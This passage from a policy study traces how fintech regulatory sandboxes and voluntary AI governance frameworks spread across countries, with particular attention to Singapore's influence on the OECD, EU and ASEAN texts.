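| 2016 | 6, including Britain's | None |
| 2017 | 12 | From October, the FCA's report on its first year |
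| 2018 and 2019 | 40 | The FCA's assessments of its own scheme |
| Early 2020 | 14 | The same |

The earliest adopters all acted on a plan, since they can't have learned from results. The FCA admitted its first group of firms to its sandbox on 7 November 2016, nine days before Singapore issued its final guidelines.

Whether later adopters had evidence that sandboxes work depends on what counts as evidence. Three-quarters of the sandboxes in the table date from 2018 or later, after the FCA had published encouraging figures about its own. Three-quarters of the firms in its first group had completed their tests. Of those, about 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment during or after the test. But the FCA had picked these firms partly because they were ready to test, and it had no comparison group. It also said it was too early to judge the effect on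 competition.

These figures should hardly change an official's mind, because hand-picked firms would probably do well whether or not sandboxes help. The law firm Winkler Partners' article *Could Taiwan's new regulatory sandbox spur innovation in its financial services industry?* nevertheless cites as grounds for "high hopes" the claim that 90% of applicants in Britain's first round had gone on to market. The FCA's 90% referred only to firms that had finished testing, most of which were still on their way to launch. That 90% comes to about 68% of all the firms accepted in that round, and would be a far smaller share of applicants.

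The first study with a proper comparison appeared in November 2020, after every sandbox in the table. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, collected data on the money that British fintech firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA had by then admitted 118 firms in five groups, which allowed two comparisons:

- They compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later, before and after entry. Entry led to about 14–15% more capital over the following two years.
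- They matched sandbox firms with firms that never entered but had the same age, industry, location and gender of chief executive. The difference was 15.1%, or roughly $700,000.

Firms also became 50% more likely to raise any money. Most of the effect came within six months of entry, and after a year it was small and no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance helped partly by signalling a firm's quality to investors. The benefit was larger for small and young firms, which investors find hard to judge. It was smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice helped too. A later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

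If the sandbox works as a certificate, investors might have moved their money from other fintech firms to those the FCA had picked. But Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of benefits beyond the participants. It is unclear whether a regulator outside Britain could reproduce this result, because a certificate's value depends on the issuer's reputation, and British firms had been raising around 18% of the world's fintech funding.

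Most governments adopted sandboxes before there was good evidence that they worked, so learning from outcomes can't explain the spread. Later evidence is more about firms' success than consumers' safety. The World Bank reports that a wish to emulate peers motivated some regulators, and a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) describes the sandbox as becoming a default option through "global norm diffusion". Both accounts fit emulation, but the rivalry among the first adopters fits competition equally well.

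### Did they learn how to run one instead?

A defender of the learning explanation could reply that regulators don't need to know whether sandboxes raise investment. They may only want to know whether an agency like theirs can run one, including how many staff it takes, whether firms apply, which rules it can lawfully relax, and whether customers get hurt. This information becomes available much sooner than evidence about investment. The FCA's 2015 plan already listed the benefits and drawbacks of each legal tool, and its 2017 report described problems in the tests, such as the volatile prices and uncertain transaction times that had limited firms using digital currencies to send money abroad.

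Decent evidence supports this reply. Singapore revised its guidelines after handling real applications, relaxing some entry criteria and allowing changes during a test. Rwanda ran a simulation to check whether a sandbox was feasible. Hong Kong's banking regulator admitted only licensed banks and their technology partners. Taiwan took advice directly from earlier adopters. None of these cases looks like superficial copying of an admired model. The Baltic study also fits, since this kind of learning should inform officials' judgments of their own capacity.

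But regulators who had learned how sandboxes were run should also have learned when not to open one. Sandboxes need many staff, and most accept only firms with a working product. The World Bank found that some jurisdictions had opened one despite having little or no fintech activity in their markets. Few firms applied, fewer were accepted, and some regulators found no firm ready to test and had to close the scheme. Singapore's authorities had said that a sandbox should be a last resort, for cases where a firm doesn't understand the rules, is unsure of them or can't meet them from the start. An official who had studied how the British or Singaporean scheme worked would have noticed that it depended on having many applicants.

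Process learning therefore seems to explain the design of many sandboxes better than the decision to open one. For small states this is mildly encouraging, because a government can report on how firms used its AI framework long before it can show that lending became fairer. The FCA published its first report 16 months after opening its sandbox. A similar report on an AI framework could help foreign officials who already want one, even if it would not persuade the others.

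### Was it a race to the bottom?

Hilary Allen argues in *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019) that if governments adopt sandboxes to attract firms, each might offer weaker rules than the last. Fintech firms sell across borders and can choose where to start. Governments want the jobs and tax revenue, and nobody lobbies hard for consumer protection except just after a crisis. Allen therefore expects regulators to compete by relaxing more rules. Allen also expects them to keep what they learn to themselves, because knowledge of a new technology helps them attract the next firm. This is a particular worry for Allen, who considers educating regulators the best justification for suspending protections.

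The CFPB is the clearest supporting case. Its older no-action letters offered limited relief, and only one firm had sought one. In December 2018 it proposed a "product sandbox" that would give firms a two-year exemption and, it claimed, protect them from state and federal enforcement and from private lawsuits. Arizona had opened the first state sandbox that March, and other states were considering their own. The FCA's plan for a global sandbox shrank. When the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of national regulators, began work in January 2019, it aimed only to share experience and help firms run tests in several countries at once.

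Regulators did consider competition for firms. The FCA's 2015 plan says that Britain had to stay attractive to remain Europe's leading fintech hub. Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, warns that EU members with cumbersome rules risk losing market share, and that differences between national rules encourage firms to shop around. Firms may do so, as *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents preliminary evidence that fintech companies are more willing to start up where regulators offer guidance or sandboxes. However, a growing fintech industry also gives regulators more reason to pay attention to it, so the causation could run the other way.

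All this supports the idea that jurisdictions raced to adopt sandboxes, but there is much less evidence that standards fell. The FCA's most common tool was a restricted authorisation, which still requires a firm to meet requirements proportionate to its test. The FCA also made firms that sent money through digital currencies guarantee full refunds if the funds went missing. EU law set minimum standards for all member states. In the United States, 22 state attorneys general objected to the CFPB's plan, arguing that the agency could not shield firms from other authorities. The World Bank found that most sandboxes include some consumer protection, although its strength varies a lot.

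Later sandboxes also do not look consistently looser than earlier ones. Hilary Allen reports that Singapore and Hong Kong, both in the first wave, set no limit on how long a test could last, while most others allowed between six months and two years. (The World Bank, a year later, found limits everywhere.) The World Economic Forum's *Fintech has outgrown sandboxes. Now it needs airports* (2024) says that sandboxes have fallen out of favour in some jurisdictions, which would be unlikely if governments were racing to loosen their rules. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to count the protections each sandbox suspends and check whether that number rises after a competing jurisdiction opens a sandbox.

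The same argument applies only weakly to voluntary AI frameworks. A framework without legal force doesn't suspend any protections, so governments can't undercut one another by relaxing it. They could still compete by promising not to legislate.

### From finance to AI

The EU's AI Act made sandboxes mandatory for governments. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or with other members. Companies can choose whether to take part. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

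*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* identifies fintech sandboxes as the inspiration for the Act's sandbox provisions. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, five months after Cornelli and colleagues published their results on British funding and a year after the World Bank judged it too early to draw firm conclusions about sandboxes. EU lawmakers thus made sandboxes compulsory with about as little evidence as earlier adopters had, and evidence of their effectiveness is still scarce.

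Governments first adopted sandboxes voluntarily, and EU law made them binding within about eight years of the first scheme. For a small state hoping to influence Brussels, this is a better precedent than anything in privacy law. It is still an imperfect one, because sandboxes began in London while the UK was in the EU and had spread through many member states before the Commission took them up.

The citations follow the same pattern. The FCA cited the CFPB in 2015, and the CFPB adopted the British term "sandbox" for its own scheme in 2018. Researchers who write about the AI Act credit the FCA. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) names Singapore, Australia and Bahrain as countries that followed the British model. The Act's recitals on sandboxes name no foreign scheme. Singapore appears in this history as a quick and capable follower rather than the source. It helped make the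 idea look normal, particularly in Asia, and perhaps advised others.

Singapore has since used the word "sandbox" for something different. In July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use generative AI with specialists who test their systems. Singapore has no general AI law, so this sandbox has few rules to relax. It gives firms practice in testing and gives the government material for future standards. The European version helps firms comply with a demanding law, and the original British one let them trade before they met every requirement. A study that counted all three as adoptions of one policy would be tracking the use of a shared name for different policies.

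## Did earlier AI guidelines spread by influence or from a common source?

Between 2018 and 2021, bodies with different members and purposes published voluntary AI principles that are hard to tell apart. Nearly all include transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. The writers may have copied one another, which would show that ideas without legal force can cross borders within months. They may also have drawn on a common source, such as human rights law, or reached the same conclusions about the same technology. Singapore published its first framework in the middle of this period, so the answer affects how much credit it can take.

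### Four international texts

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The European Commission sets up its expert group on AI |
| September 2018 to February 2019 | The OECD's expert group holds four meetings |
| 18 December 2018 | The EU group publishes a draft of its guidelines |
| 23 January 2019 | Singapore launches its first edition |
| 8 April 2019 | The EU group publishes its final guidelines |
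| 22 May 2019 | OECD ministers adopt their AI principles |
| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 ministers adopt a version of the OECD principles |
| 21 January 2020 | Singapore launches its second edition |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt their recommendation |

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the EU group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission asked the group's 52 members to build on existing guidance and produce something that practitioners could use. Their first theoretical input was a statement by another Commission advisory body, which covers the ethics of science. After receiving more than 500 comments on its draft, the group settled on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements and a list of questions for developers.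 The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

The OECD's group had more than 50 members, and a committee of governments turned the group's work into the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. It has no legal force, but the OECD expects governments that sign it to do their best to carry it out. Computer Law Review International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists the original signatories as the 36 OECD members and six other countries, which did not include Singapore.

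Less than three weeks later, the ministers of the G20 (2019) issued a joint statement that described their own AI principles as non-binding and "drawn from" the OECD's. Because the ministers named their source, we can establish this influence without measuring text distance or tracing the process. However, in the annex that sets out the principles, the G20 (2019) "supports" the section addressed to everyone but only "takes note" of the section that tells governments what to do. China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, thus accepted principles that no Chinese official had helped the OECD's expert group to write.

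UNESCO took longer to produce its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. An expert group began drafting it in 2020, when the other three texts were already public, and 193 member states negotiated over the draft before adopting it. The United States had left the organisation and had no vote. The Recommendation covers more subjects than the earlier texts, including culture and gender, and it opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO's drafters almost certainly knew what the OECD and the EU had written, but they evidently did more than copy it.

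### Who wrote them

The expert groups overlapped considerably. The OECD's published membership list includes two European Commission officials and an assistant director-general of UNESCO. It also includes Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist who had already joined the EU's group, according to Bdaily's *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on AI strategy* (2018). Some companies took part in both the EU's and the OECD's groups. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* mentions IBM and Element AI, a Canadian start-up, and the two companies also had employees in the OECD's group. The PDPC later thanked the same companies for feedback on Singapore's second edition.

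| Participant | EU expert group | OECD expert group | Singapore's second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozha Boujemaa | Member | Member | Not named |
| Robert Kroplewski, adviser to Poland's digital minister | Member | Member | Not named |
| IBM and Element AI | Members | Members | Gave feedback |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Chair of its AI ethics initiative was a member | Managing director was a member | Supplied some of the principles |
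| Singapore's IMDA | Took part, probably as an observer | Member | Wrote it, as the PDPC |

Only three governments from outside the OECD had members in the OECD's group: Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD lists Singapore's member as Xinrong Yang, an international manager at IMDA. According to *Yeong Zee Kin*, a short biography from the Future of Privacy Forum, the official who led the work on Singapore's framework was also a member. The two may have shared the seat.

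Because of this overlap, the EU, OECD and UNESCO texts are closer to records of one long discussion than to three independent judgments about what AI principles should contain. This is a mild form of Galton's problem. The overlap also means that an idea could have passed from a Singaporean official to the OECD, and from there to Brussels, without being cited. But shared membership shows only that ideas had the opportunity to spread this way.

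Influence sometimes leaves a trace in the wording. The first of the EU group's seven requirements in 2019 was "human agency and oversight". The OECD's principles that year asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". When the OECD revised its text in 2024, it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The phrase was in wide use by then, so the OECD's drafters may not have taken it straight from the EU guidelines, but it most likely originated with the EU group.

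### What the counts of principles show

Two research teams counted how often each principle recurred. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies into 11 principles, none of which appeared in all 84. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. They found that more recent documents tended to cover all eight.

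| Theme | Share of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents | Share of Fjeld and colleagues' 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility, or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Freedom and autonomy, or human control | 40% | 69% |
| Sustainability | 17% | Not a separate theme |
| Solidarity | 7% | Not a separate theme |

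The counts depend on the researchers' methods. Privacy appears in barely half of the larger sample and in nearly all of the smaller one, partly because Fjeld and colleagues chose prominent documents and grouped related ideas into broad themes. The samples also leaned towards rich countries. About 40% of Jobin and colleagues' documents came from the United States or Britain, and none came from an individual African or South American country. The researchers were not entirely separate from the process they were studying, since two of the Berkman Klein Center's staff had served on the OECD's expert group.

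A principle that appears in most guidelines is poor evidence of copying when two documents share it. Suppose a ministry that copies another's text always keeps its principles, while a ministry working alone includes transparency 87% of the time. Finding transparency in both texts then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15. Solidarity is rarer, so a match on it would multiply the odds by about 14. The 87% figure is probably too high, because some of the 84 documents copied others, but even at 60% a match on transparency would multiply the odds by less than two. A researcher also cannot multiply these factors together for each extra match, because principles tend to appear together.

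The shared principles are older than AI policy. Three of the EU group's four principles closely resemble ones that medical ethicists have taught since the late 1970s: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and justice. The group derived its principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The OECD invoked the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its own privacy standards, and the PDPC refers to the OECD's privacy principles. A drafter in 2019 who knew some medical ethics and privacy law would have written a fairly similar list without reading any of the other AI texts.

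Drafters also used the same words for different things. Jobin and colleagues found that documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it bound and how to put it into practice. The EU group, for example, made auditability part of accountability, one of its seven requirements. Singapore's second edition lists auditability as a principle that lets interested third parties probe an algorithm. Yet in another annex the PDPC expects audits only when a regulator asks for one or when a supplier has to help a customer answer a regulator, and says the cost should be weighed against the benefit. Counting shared principles would show the EU and Singapore agreeing about auditability, although a company could meet Singapore's expectations without any outsider seeing its algorithm.

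### What Singapore took

Singapore's borrowing is unusually easy to document because the PDPC listed its sources. It compiled existing principles in an annex instead of writing its own, and concentrated on turning those principles into steps for companies. A footnote lists five sources: IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, principles from an American software trade association, a list by researchers who study fairness in machine learning, a European Commission paper on human-centric AI, and the OECD Recommendation.

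The wording confirms the footnote. Under "accountability", Singapore's annex and the OECD Recommendation share the 13 consecutive words "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for the respect of". Both sentences then refer to people's roles, the context and the state of the art. The annex's entries on accuracy and auditability follow the machine learning researchers' list nearly as closely. The advice in the body of the framework, with its matrix and company examples, is much more Singapore's own.

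The Commission and OECD papers appeared in April and May 2019, after Singapore's first edition, so the PDPC must have added them for the second. The other three sources are older and come mostly from American or international professional groups. Singapore therefore learned first from engineers, researchers and a trade association, and then from governments.

Evidence of borrowing from Singapore in these years is thin. Smuha, who coordinated the EU group, names Singapore alongside Japan, Canada and Dubai as places outside the EU that had made AI principles part of their strategies. This shows that Smuha knew about Singapore's work, but not that the group used it. A researcher could look for more evidence in the responses to the group's consultation, which the Commission published where commenters consented to publication. The consultation lasted six weeks from 18 December 2018, and Singapore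 launched the first edition of its framework during that time. The OECD's group, which had a Singaporean official as a member, also met after the launch. Any influence from Singapore on these texts probably came in those few weeks.

In the second edition's foreword, Singapore's minister says the framework's unique contribution was to turn ethical principles into practical recommendations. Smuha makes almost the same claim for the EU group, describing the practical side as "so far uncharted territory". Singapore and the EU group were both working on this in the winter of 2018–19, and the five weeks between the EU's draft and Singapore's launch left little time for either to copy the other's published text. They had most likely noticed the same gap. But their lists of questions for companies could have influenced each other. The EU group included a pilot list in its April 2019 guidelines, Singapore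 released its self-assessment guide in January 2020, and the EU group published its final list that July.

Singapore continued to contribute to international AI governance after 2020. IMDA officials have joined the OECD's network of AI experts and used that platform to present the Singapore Consensus in the OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety*. More than 100 experts from 11 countries helped write the Consensus, which is a research agenda. Because Singapore organised that work, it is better placed to be a source for others than it was in 2019.

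### Have AI policies converged since?

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published national AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and kept those they could read in English. The result was 74 national strategies, counting updates separately, and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. For each strategy, they recorded whether each goal, approach and principle on their list was present, and saved the passage that justified each decision.

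| What the strategy contains | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or concentrated on legislation, and fewer than 35 included human dignity or diversity. Faveri and Bhasin describe this as divergence within convergence, meaning that governments agree on general language but differ on the substance. This part of their argument is convincing, and it matches what Jobin and colleagues found seven years earlier.

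They also claim that convergence sped up after 2020, which is harder to accept. They define convergence as movement from different starting points towards a common one, but mostly measure how many strategies contain each code in each year. They acknowledge that these totals rise and fall with the number of strategies, which was 18 in 2019 and five in 2022. A code that 71 of 74 strategies contain also leaves little room for convergence. Governments may have agreed from the start that an AI strategy should fund research, since it is hard to imagine one that didn't.

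Faveri and Bhasin see more of a pattern within regions. African strategies matched the African Union's most closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used it as a blueprint. This explanation is more plausible for later strategies, such as Kenya's from 2025. Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda published theirs before the African Union adopted its own in 2024, so their resemblance to it must have another cause, and some of their ideas may have influenced the African Union's strategy. Faveri and Bhasin say the causes of convergence remain underexplored.

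A more cautious study looks at a narrower policy, the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They checked each register for 23 possible fields, such as the system's name, the responsible organisation and the legal basis for using it, and measured the overlap between every pair of registers using Jaccard similarity. This is 1 minus the Jaccard distance, so here a high number means that two registers are alike.

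Similarity across 120 pairs of registers averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. All the registers listed a system's name and the organisation responsible, but otherwise they differed widely. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal against a decision, and only the American and Dutch ones included questions about risks. Chile and Colombia, which are in the same region, had the most similar registers, but the next closest match was between Mexico's and one compiled in Europe.

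If governments copy whatever is current, registers that appeared at about the same time should resemble each other more. Das and Guha compared 82 pairs of registers launched within two years of each other with 38 pairs launched further apart. Average similarity was 0.540 for the closer pairs and 0.504 for the others. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffled the launch dates among the registers many times. About 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the comparison is not good evidence that timing mattered.

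Das and Guha had decided beforehand to treat similarity as an exploratory sign of diffusion. They point out that registers can look alike simply because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system. Identifying a mechanism, they say, requires evidence of actual links, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance. Their negative result is also uncertain, because a comparison of so few registers could easily miss a real but modest effect, and one government can copy another several years later. The results are most useful as a shortlist, with Chile and Colombia at the top, for someone willing to interview the officials.

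The study uses the label "register" for very different things. Singapore's is a catalogue of technologies on offer, with eight of the 23 fields, and nearly half its records come from one university. The American register lists thousands of systems that federal agencies use or are developing.

### A voluntary framework from a large state

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organises a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like Singapore's framework, it is voluntary, but the US has the world's largest economy, so comparing the two should help separate the effect of economic size from that of legal status.

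State legislatures gave NIST's AI framework some legal weight. As enacted in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, and made the framework one of the standards for judging whether a programme was reasonable. Companies lobbied against the Act, and the state delayed its start from February to June 2026. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Neither legislature ordered companies to follow NIST's guidance, but both made it legally safer to do so.

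NIST's framework has spread more loosely abroad. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, proposes a Canadian adaptation that keeps the four functions and adds federal and provincial requirements. Canada's general AI bill died in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not replace it, which left companies facing different rules in different provinces. Etemad offers them a single set of controls, 31 in the first version and 57 in the second. The proposal comes from a private firm and is demonstrated on three invented cases, so it is evidence that a Canadian consultant found NIST's text a convenient base, but not that the Canadian government did. Etemad's choice of texts is still informative, because the review of major frameworks covers NIST's, the EU AI Act, two ISO standards and the OECD principles but leaves out Singapore's.

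Colorado and Texas legislators were referring to a standard from their own federal government that many of their companies already used, so their example doesn't show that size alone determines which frameworks spread between countries. The fair comparison for Singapore would be a foreign parliament that wrote NIST's framework into law, and the Canadian proposal is well short of that. Part of NIST's advantage is that the United States has fifty state legislatures that might cite its framework, while Singapore has one legislature.

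Market size alone cannot explain the OECD's influence, because it has no consumer market and cannot issue fines. Yet NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD Recommendation, as EU lawmakers later did for the AI Act, so the wording of a voluntary text reached two of the four major regulators. The OECD did have a membership that included most of the governments it hoped to influence, and their officials had helped write the text. Singapore has acted as though it understands the value of such involvement, joining the OECD's expert groups and mapping AI Verify onto NIST's framework instead of competing with it.

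Colorado's 2024 Act accepted NIST's framework by name. It also allowed companies to rely on another nationally or internationally recognised framework if it was at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. A company could have put Singapore's framework forward under that clause, but it would have had to prove the equivalence.

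## Did Singapore's framework shape Southeast Asia's?

Singapore led the writing of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, so a company in Southeast Asia would find it easier than one in Colorado to show that Singapore's framework matches the local standard. ASEAN, which then had ten members, launched the voluntary guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend rather than generate text or images. The guide and Singapore's framework are both public and in English, so readers can compare them to check whether Allen and colleagues were right to see Singapore's influence in the guide.

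### The copied passages

The central chapter of ASEAN's Guide covers the same four areas as the PDPC's 2020 framework, in the same order and under the same headings. Both texts define each area in one sentence, and the two versions differ only in punctuation.

| Area | Words in the definition | Difference between the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance structures and measures | 20 | None |
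| Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making | 29 | ASEAN adds a comma after "i.e." |
| Operations management | 14 | ASEAN adds a comma after "selecting" |
| Stakeholder interaction and communication | 14 | None |

The PDPC's definition of operations management, for example, is "Issues to be considered when developing, selecting and maintaining AI models, including data management". All 14 of its distinct words appear in both texts, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 14/14, or 0. The distance is also 0 for two-word and three-word sequences, and the same is true of the other three definitions.

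The sentence that introduces the four areas is almost as close to Singapore's wording. ASEAN's drafters changed the opening and kept the next 18 words out of 24, a distance of 0.25. The Guide's introduction also shares 16 consecutive words with the foreword Singapore's minister signed in 2020.

Independent drafters would be very unlikely to produce such long matches, and a shared mistake strengthens the case for copying. A definition in both texts refers to helping "organisations in setting its risk appetite", where "its" should be "their". The headings also show that the drafters used Singapore's 2020 edition. The 2019 edition called two of the areas "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" and "Customer Relationship Management". The PDPC renamed them in 2020, and the Guide uses the new names.

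### What ASEAN took from elsewhere

The four definitions total 77 words, and the Guide is more than 80 pages long. Because these passages were picked for matching, their distance of 0 doesn't measure the whole document and can't be compared with the whole-text distances for data protection laws. On that scale, even India's copy of a British companies act scored 0.541. The distance between the full texts would certainly be well above 0, because the drafters took much of the Guide from other sources.

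The PDPC has two guiding principles, that decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. ASEAN has seven:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

*From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), a study for a Singaporean research institute, traces these principles to UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU expert group's guidelines. One of the principles, "privacy and data governance", has exactly the same name as one of the EU group's seven requirements.

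ASEAN also replaced Singapore's definition of AI. The PDPC describes AI as technologies that "seek to simulate human traits" such as reasoning and learning. ASEAN defines it as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives, wording from NIST's 2023 framework. ASEAN took its example of how a company might pass difficult cases up to senior managers from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators.

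ASEAN added to what it took from Singapore. It kept the matrix of probability and severity and the three levels of human involvement, and it sorted systems into minimal, medium and high risk. It advised companies to consider local norms, since a product acceptable in one member state may offend people in another. It also recommended that governments train workers, fund research and support start-ups. *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, concludes that the two texts share their core components and are similar in substance, but that ASEAN's has its own features, such as questions for a company to ask at each stage of a system's life.

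The Guide's citations don't show how much of its wording comes from Singapore's framework, the only source that the drafters demonstrably copied at length in the central chapter. The introduction names the framework and the OECD Recommendation as examples of what governments and international bodies had published, but it names UNESCO's and the EU's texts as the ones that the drafters consulted. Other pages refer to Singapore more often, including references to its self-assessment guide, AI Verify and a certificate course run by the Singapore Computer Society. Of the six organisations in the Guide's case studies, two are Singapore government bodies and a third, UCARE.AI, is a Singaporean company.

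### Who wrote the Guide

ASEAN's digital masterplan for the years to 2025, which predates ChatGPT, called for regional guidance on AI governance and ethics. In February 2023, ASEAN ministers agreed to produce a guide. That June, Potkin and Wongcha-um reported in *Southeast Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code*, citing three sources, that Singapore was leading the talks. Singapore was also due to chair the digital ministers' meeting that would approve the guide.

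Singapore's regulator, IMDA, now also says in *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* that it led the Guide's development and consulted member states, foreign partners and companies. IMDA has an interest in claiming the credit, but Potkin and Wongcha-um's sources gave the same account eight months before the text was finished. Because the PDPC is part of IMDA, the agency that led the drafting had also written the copied passages.

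In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that Meta, IBM and Google had received a confidential draft of the Guide for comment. An IBM executive was pleased that the draft aligned closely with NIST's framework, and the definition of AI in the final version is consistent with that. A researcher would have to compare the draft with the published Guide to find out what the companies changed.

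ASEAN set up a working group on AI governance in March 2024, as the Guide had recommended. Singapore's IMDA chairs it. Singapore handed the chair of the ministers' meeting to Thailand in January 2025 but still chaired the working group eight months later, by which time the group's remit had grown to cover all of ASEAN's work on AI. The working group has therefore given Singapore a longer-lasting position than the ministerial chair, which rotates. Microsoft and Google also have access to the group, which has held a seminar with one and a training programme with the other.

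### What the European Union wanted

While Singapore was leading the drafting, the EU was trying to persuade Asian governments to follow its AI Act, which was still a draft. *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark*, a July 2023 Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, reported that the EU and its members had sent officials for talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines. The officials wanted rules that would make companies disclose AI-generated content and the use of copyrighted material. Seven people close to the talks described a lukewarm response.

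By October, officials in three ASEAN countries had told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. Unlike the AI Act, the draft Guide had no category of unacceptable uses, and it left each country to decide how to respond to deepfakes and misinformation. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU wanted similar principles, not full harmonisation.

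Judged by that modest aim, the EU did fairly well, since its 2019 guidelines helped shape the Guide's principles. The guidelines were voluntary, like Singapore's framework, so ASEAN's drafters could adopt whichever parts they liked. The AI Act was harder to promote because it was unfinished and included fines.

ASEAN has no power to make laws and all its policies are voluntary, so it would have published a voluntary guide whoever led the drafting. The Guide's lack of legal force therefore doesn't show that Singapore's approach prevailed over the EU's. Evidence of Singapore's influence has to come from what the Guide recommends.

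### Which route did the text take?

Coercion can be set aside because the record does not show Singapore offering rewards or threatening penalties. Learning from results is also unlikely. Singapore's framework came with examples of companies that had followed it, but none of the accounts of the drafting mentions an evaluation of whether lending, hiring or anything else had improved. Competition for investment may have made other members more receptive. The officials who spoke to Reuters wanted to protect innovation, and technology executives praised the draft because it limited the cost of compliance. But competition explains a general preference for light guidance better than it explains the choice of Singapore's four headings.

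Word-for-word copying is normally a sign of emulation, but it is a weaker sign here because Singapore was largely copying itself. Officials from the other nine governments took part in a process that Singapore led, commented on the text and endorsed it, rather than looking for a model and choosing Singapore's.

Socialisation fits this record best, though a government can endorse a voluntary guide without changing its views. Interviews with Thai or Vietnamese officials could show whether they proposed a different structure and, if so, why they gave it up. Without Singapore, ASEAN would probably have based its advice to companies on the UNESCO, EU or NIST texts that it used elsewhere. The wording and layout of the central chapter therefore very likely came from Singapore, but the decision to have a guide did not.

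### The same headings again in 2025

In January 2025 ASEAN added a guide to generative AI. Its nine headings are the nine dimensions of the framework that Singapore had published the previous May, in the same order. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) confirms that the guide "took reference from" Singapore's framework and adapted it to the region.

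| Heading in both texts | What the 2025 guide proposes for ASEAN |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Collect data sets in regional languages and coordinate data protection |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree what developers should disclose |
| Incident reporting | Agree what counts as an incident and how to track it |
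| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Share ways of finding vulnerabilities and write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share methods of showing where content came from |
| Safety and alignment research | Share research and connect national safety institutes |
| AI for public good | Collect good examples and run public education |

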